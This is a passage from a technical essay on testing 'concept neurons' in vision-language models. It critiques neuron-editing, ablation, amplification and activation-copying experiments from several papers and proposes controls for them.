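Pan and colleagues also tried to replace a word instead of disrupting it. They changed the output rows of the word's top neurons, usually five, so that those neurons would promote another word. Before the edit, LLaVA described one photograph as "a white cat sleeping in a tree". After it, LLaVA wrote "a white monkey sleeping in a tree".

They repeated this with "clock", "iPhone" and "food" as replacements, and in InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 as well as LLaVA. All 12 captions lost the cat and gained the new word. In five, nothing else changed. Others were odder, such as mPLUG-Owl2's "a clock clocking in a tree trunk". Some of the additional changes are expected, because the model writes the rest of the caption after the new word, and "sleeping" is less likely to follow "clock" than "cat".

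In another test, they edited LLaVA using a photograph of a bird on a beach, then showed the edited model two other photographs. With "cat" as the new word, the model described a bird in a puddle on a city street as "a cat sitting in a puddle of water". With "horse", it described the same photograph as a horse in a pond. The caption for the other photograph, of a river with a waterfall, stayed the same in both cases. Neither new caption for the puddle photograph mentions the street, so the edit affected more than the animal.

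This looks like strong evidence that the selected neurons stand for "bird". But the way the edit works makes it much weaker. For a neuron with activation o_i and output row w, Pan and colleagues look for the change Δw that minimises

loss = o_i (w + Δw)·(u_old − u_new) + β‖Δw‖

where u_old and u_new are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the old and new words. The first term becomes smaller as the neuron's output favours the new word over the old one. The second penalises large changes, with β = 4. The gradient of the loss with respect to Δw is

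o_i (u_old − u_new) + β Δw/‖Δw‖

The original row w doesn't appear in it. The change starts at zero and gradient descent moves against the gradient, so for a neuron with positive activation, the first step points along u_new − u_old, towards "cat" and away from "bird". The penalty acts along the same line, so later steps stay on it.

The size of the change depends on the neuron's activation. If D is the length of u_new − u_old, each step of size α lengthens the change by α(o_i D − β). Pan and colleagues used 1,000 steps of 0.001, so with plain gradient descent the final length is approximately

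‖Δw‖ ≈ o_i D − 4

if o_i D is greater than 4, and close to zero otherwise. Suppose that D is 2. A neuron with an activation of 5 then gets a change of length 6. This moves the balance between the two words by 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 logits in favour of the new one, before the final rescaling. A neuron with an activation of 0.02 gets practically no change.

Neurons E and F from the discussion of noise have the same activation, but E's output row promotes "horse" and F's promotes line breaks. The algorithm would add the same vector to both rows. The original row still matters a little, because E continues to promote the old word and the edit has to overcome that. But the edit could work through any neuron that is active enough when the model is about to produce the old word, regardless of what the neuron's original row promotes.

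The results for the other photographs are therefore mainly evidence about when the neurons are active. The neurons must have been active on both birds and were probably much less active on the river. If they had been strongly active for every noun, the edit would probably have put a cat or a horse in the description of the river too. But one unrelated photograph is weak evidence, and the result doesn't show that the neurons' original weights produced the word "bird".

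The paper's main text reports no edits to random neurons, but that comparison would have added little, because the algorithm leaves inactive neurons almost unchanged. A better control would edit neurons that are as active as the selected ones when the model is about to output "bird" but whose output rows are unrelated to birds. If editing these neurons also made the model describe birds as cats, the original edit would not support ranking neurons by contribution score over simply ranking them by activation.

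### Why a successful edit says little about location

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to edit a fact is where the model carries it, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of a sentence, restored the original feed-forward outputs in five neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. They then used an editing method called ROME to give the model a false answer by changing the weights of a single layer, and did this separately for nine layers.

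The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 percent. In layer 6, where researchers normally apply ROME to GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well when tracing found more information about the fact there (correlation −0.13).

Part of this result could be a ceiling effect. In every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96 percent of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability, so little variation was left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing and strengthening facts. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average. Much of the variation was left to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

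Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Similarly, the neurons that changed LLaVA's description from a bird to a cat may not be the ones that had made it write "bird". Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing answer different questions, so success in one may not confirm the other. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong.

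In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) added the comparison with random locations. They worked with Alpaca-7B, a text-only model with 1,024 attention heads, and selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. To make the model more truthful, they shifted each head's output by the average difference between its activations for true and false answers. This worked much better in the selected heads than in 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10^−8).

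They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as a trained change across all heads. Of 24 heads drawn at random and edited individually, five each matched the result of training the whole model on their own, though none of the five had distinguished true from false answers particularly well.

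A difference from random units can therefore be highly significant and still depend on the kind of intervention. Wang and Veitch suggest that the first comparison was unfair because the ranking and the edit used the same activations, so a head that distinguished true from false poorly would also have received a poor direction for its edit. The editing algorithm of Pan and colleagues has a similar bias because it changes active neurons a lot and inactive ones very little.

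How far this applies to concept neurons is debatable. A head writes many numbers at once, so a trained edit can change its output in more ways than that of a single neuron, which can only scale one output row up or down. The experiment also concerned truthfulness, a much broader property than the presence of a horse.

A trained edit adds new content to a model, so it shows what a location can be made to do, whereas ablation only removes what was already there. Wang and Veitch's result therefore weakens the evidence from editing far more than the evidence from ablation. A defender of concept neurons could accept that many neurons can be edited to produce "monkey" and still maintain that only a few of them normally produce "cat".

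### Adding the concept instead of removing it

Testing for sufficiency requires strengthening or adding the neurons' activity, most simply by amplifying it. When Basile and colleagues multiplied the outputs of 32 heads by 5, the model used more colour words. With heads selected for sentiments or quantities, the number of matching words also rose by more than 60 percent. With 16 heads, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A black and brown dog wearing a pink sweater". A young woman with a smile became a "happy girl" with a "big smile".

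Such increases are better evidence than losses that the heads promote the concept, but five times the normal output may be more than a head ever produces by itself. In that case, amplification shows what the head can do, but not necessarily what it did in the original caption. Amplification also has no effect on neurons whose output is zero. If the "horse" neurons are inactive on a photograph of an empty field, amplifying them won't add a horse to the caption.

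Copying activations avoids both problems. The researcher runs the model on a photograph of a horse, records the activations of the top-ranked neurons, and inserts them while the model describes a photograph without a horse. Each neuron then has a value that it reaches on a real photograph, although the combination with the other neurons' values may be unusual. Sato and Takagi's edited photographs, with the object painted out, would suit this test because the rest of the scene stays in place.

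In the example with G and H, suppose that the only effect of painting out the horse is to silence these two neurons. The lead of "horse" falls from 4 to −2, and the model writes "cow". Copying either neuron's activation back in raises the lead to 1, so "horse" returns. Each neuron is therefore sufficient in this scene, although neither is necessary. A test that adds one neuron at a time finds both, but removing one at a time would miss them because the remaining neuron keeps the lead at 1.

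Whether the neurons are sufficient also depends on the scene. In a photograph of a kitchen, "horse" might score 8 below the leading word. Copying both neurons would reduce the gap to 2, and the caption would still describe a kitchen.

Copying activations needs controls similar to those for removing neurons. The researcher should copy the activations of an equal number of matched neurons from the horse photograph, and also copy the top-ranked neurons' activations from a photograph of a cow. If the cow activations produce "horse" as often as the horse activations do, the top-ranked neurons may represent large animals in general.

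If copying activations makes the model write "horse", that doesn't by itself show whether the neurons help it recognize horses or only help it produce the word. Neurons that promote "horse" regardless of the source would also produce the word if the researcher activated them just before the model chose it. Copying activations only at the image patches would be more informative, because they could then affect the caption only through attention.

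### When disabling neurons changes little

A null result has at least as many explanations as a positive one. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, looked for neurons specific to five kinds of image: everyday scenes, medical images, driving scenes, satellite and aerial images, and documents. They recorded how often each neuron was active for each kind and selected the 1 percent whose activity was most concentrated in one or two of them. They then deactivated the neurons for each kind while the model answered questions about such images. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the answers hardly changed:

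| Images | Score before | Language-model neurons off | Image-encoder neurons off | Shift from language-model neurons (%) | Shift from image-encoder neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 74.9 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 0.01 | 17.19 |
| Medical | 34.4 | 34.5 | 34.3 | 0.01 | 30.98 |
| Driving | 20.6 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 0.02 | 35.74 |
| Satellite and aerial | 42.5 | 41.0 | 42.1 | 0.02 | 49.90 |
| Documents | 59.2 | 59.0 | 58.3 | 0.10 | 46.75 |

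The last two columns give the length of the change in the model's final hidden state as a share of that state's original length. Huo and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't make full use of information specific to each kind of image, because its hidden state changes a lot while its answers barely change.

This reading fits the image encoder, but not the language model. Deactivating the selected neurons in the language model moved the final state by at most a tenth of a percent, so the small effect on the answers is weak evidence about whether the model uses the information. The selection method may explain the small shift. It counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero, so it can select neurons that respond to only one kind of image, but always weakly.

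Huo and colleagues compared the shifts with those from deactivating the same number of random neurons, drawn from all parts of the model. Deactivating the selected neurons in all parts at once moved LLaVA-NeXT's final state 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as deactivating random ones. The largest loss in score was 4.0 points, on satellite and aerial images with all the selected neurons off. Huo and colleagues report no scores for random neurons, so we can't tell whether even that loss depended on which neurons were deactivated.

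LLaVA-NeXT's apparent improvement on driving scenes is doubtful. Its score also rose from 20.6 to 24.2 when the researchers deactivated only projector neurons, even though this changed the final state by 0.0 percent. InstructBLIP, the other model in the study, has the same original score of 20.6. A mistake in LLaVA-NeXT's original score, or variation in the automatic scoring, seems more likely than a real benefit.

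When disabling neurons has little effect on the output, there are several possible explanations, and different checks can help to separate them:

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The intervention barely changed the model | Measure the perturbation size |
| The answer had a large lead | Record log-odds as well as answers |
| Other neurons carried the same information | Remove larger groups, or copy the activations into another image |
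| Later layers compensated | Hold later neurons at their original activations |
| The ranking selected the wrong neurons | Test the top neurons from another ranking |
| The test had too few images | Calculate the uncertainty, and include an intervention with a known effect |
| The neurons play no part in the output | Rule out the other explanations |

The null result for InstructBLIP is more informative. Deactivating the selected neurons in its language model changed the final state by 7 to 12 percent, yet the scores rose slightly for all five kinds of image. The intervention clearly reached the end of the model, so it was not too weak to detect. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the correct answers may have led the alternatives by enough to survive a considerable loss of support.

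A small effect from removing one set of neurons also doesn't mean that the model could do without all similar neurons. Xu and colleagues removed neurons in LLaVA-1.5 that responded strongly to neither images nor words. Removing 3.2 percent of all neurons this way lowered the accuracy of the model's answers about images from 65.6 to 64.1 percent, and removing 14.6 percent lowered it to 58.9 percent. Removing random sets of the same sizes lowered it more, to 62.9 and 54.3 percent. The weakly responding neurons therefore mattered less than average, but removing the larger set still lowered accuracy by almost 7 points.
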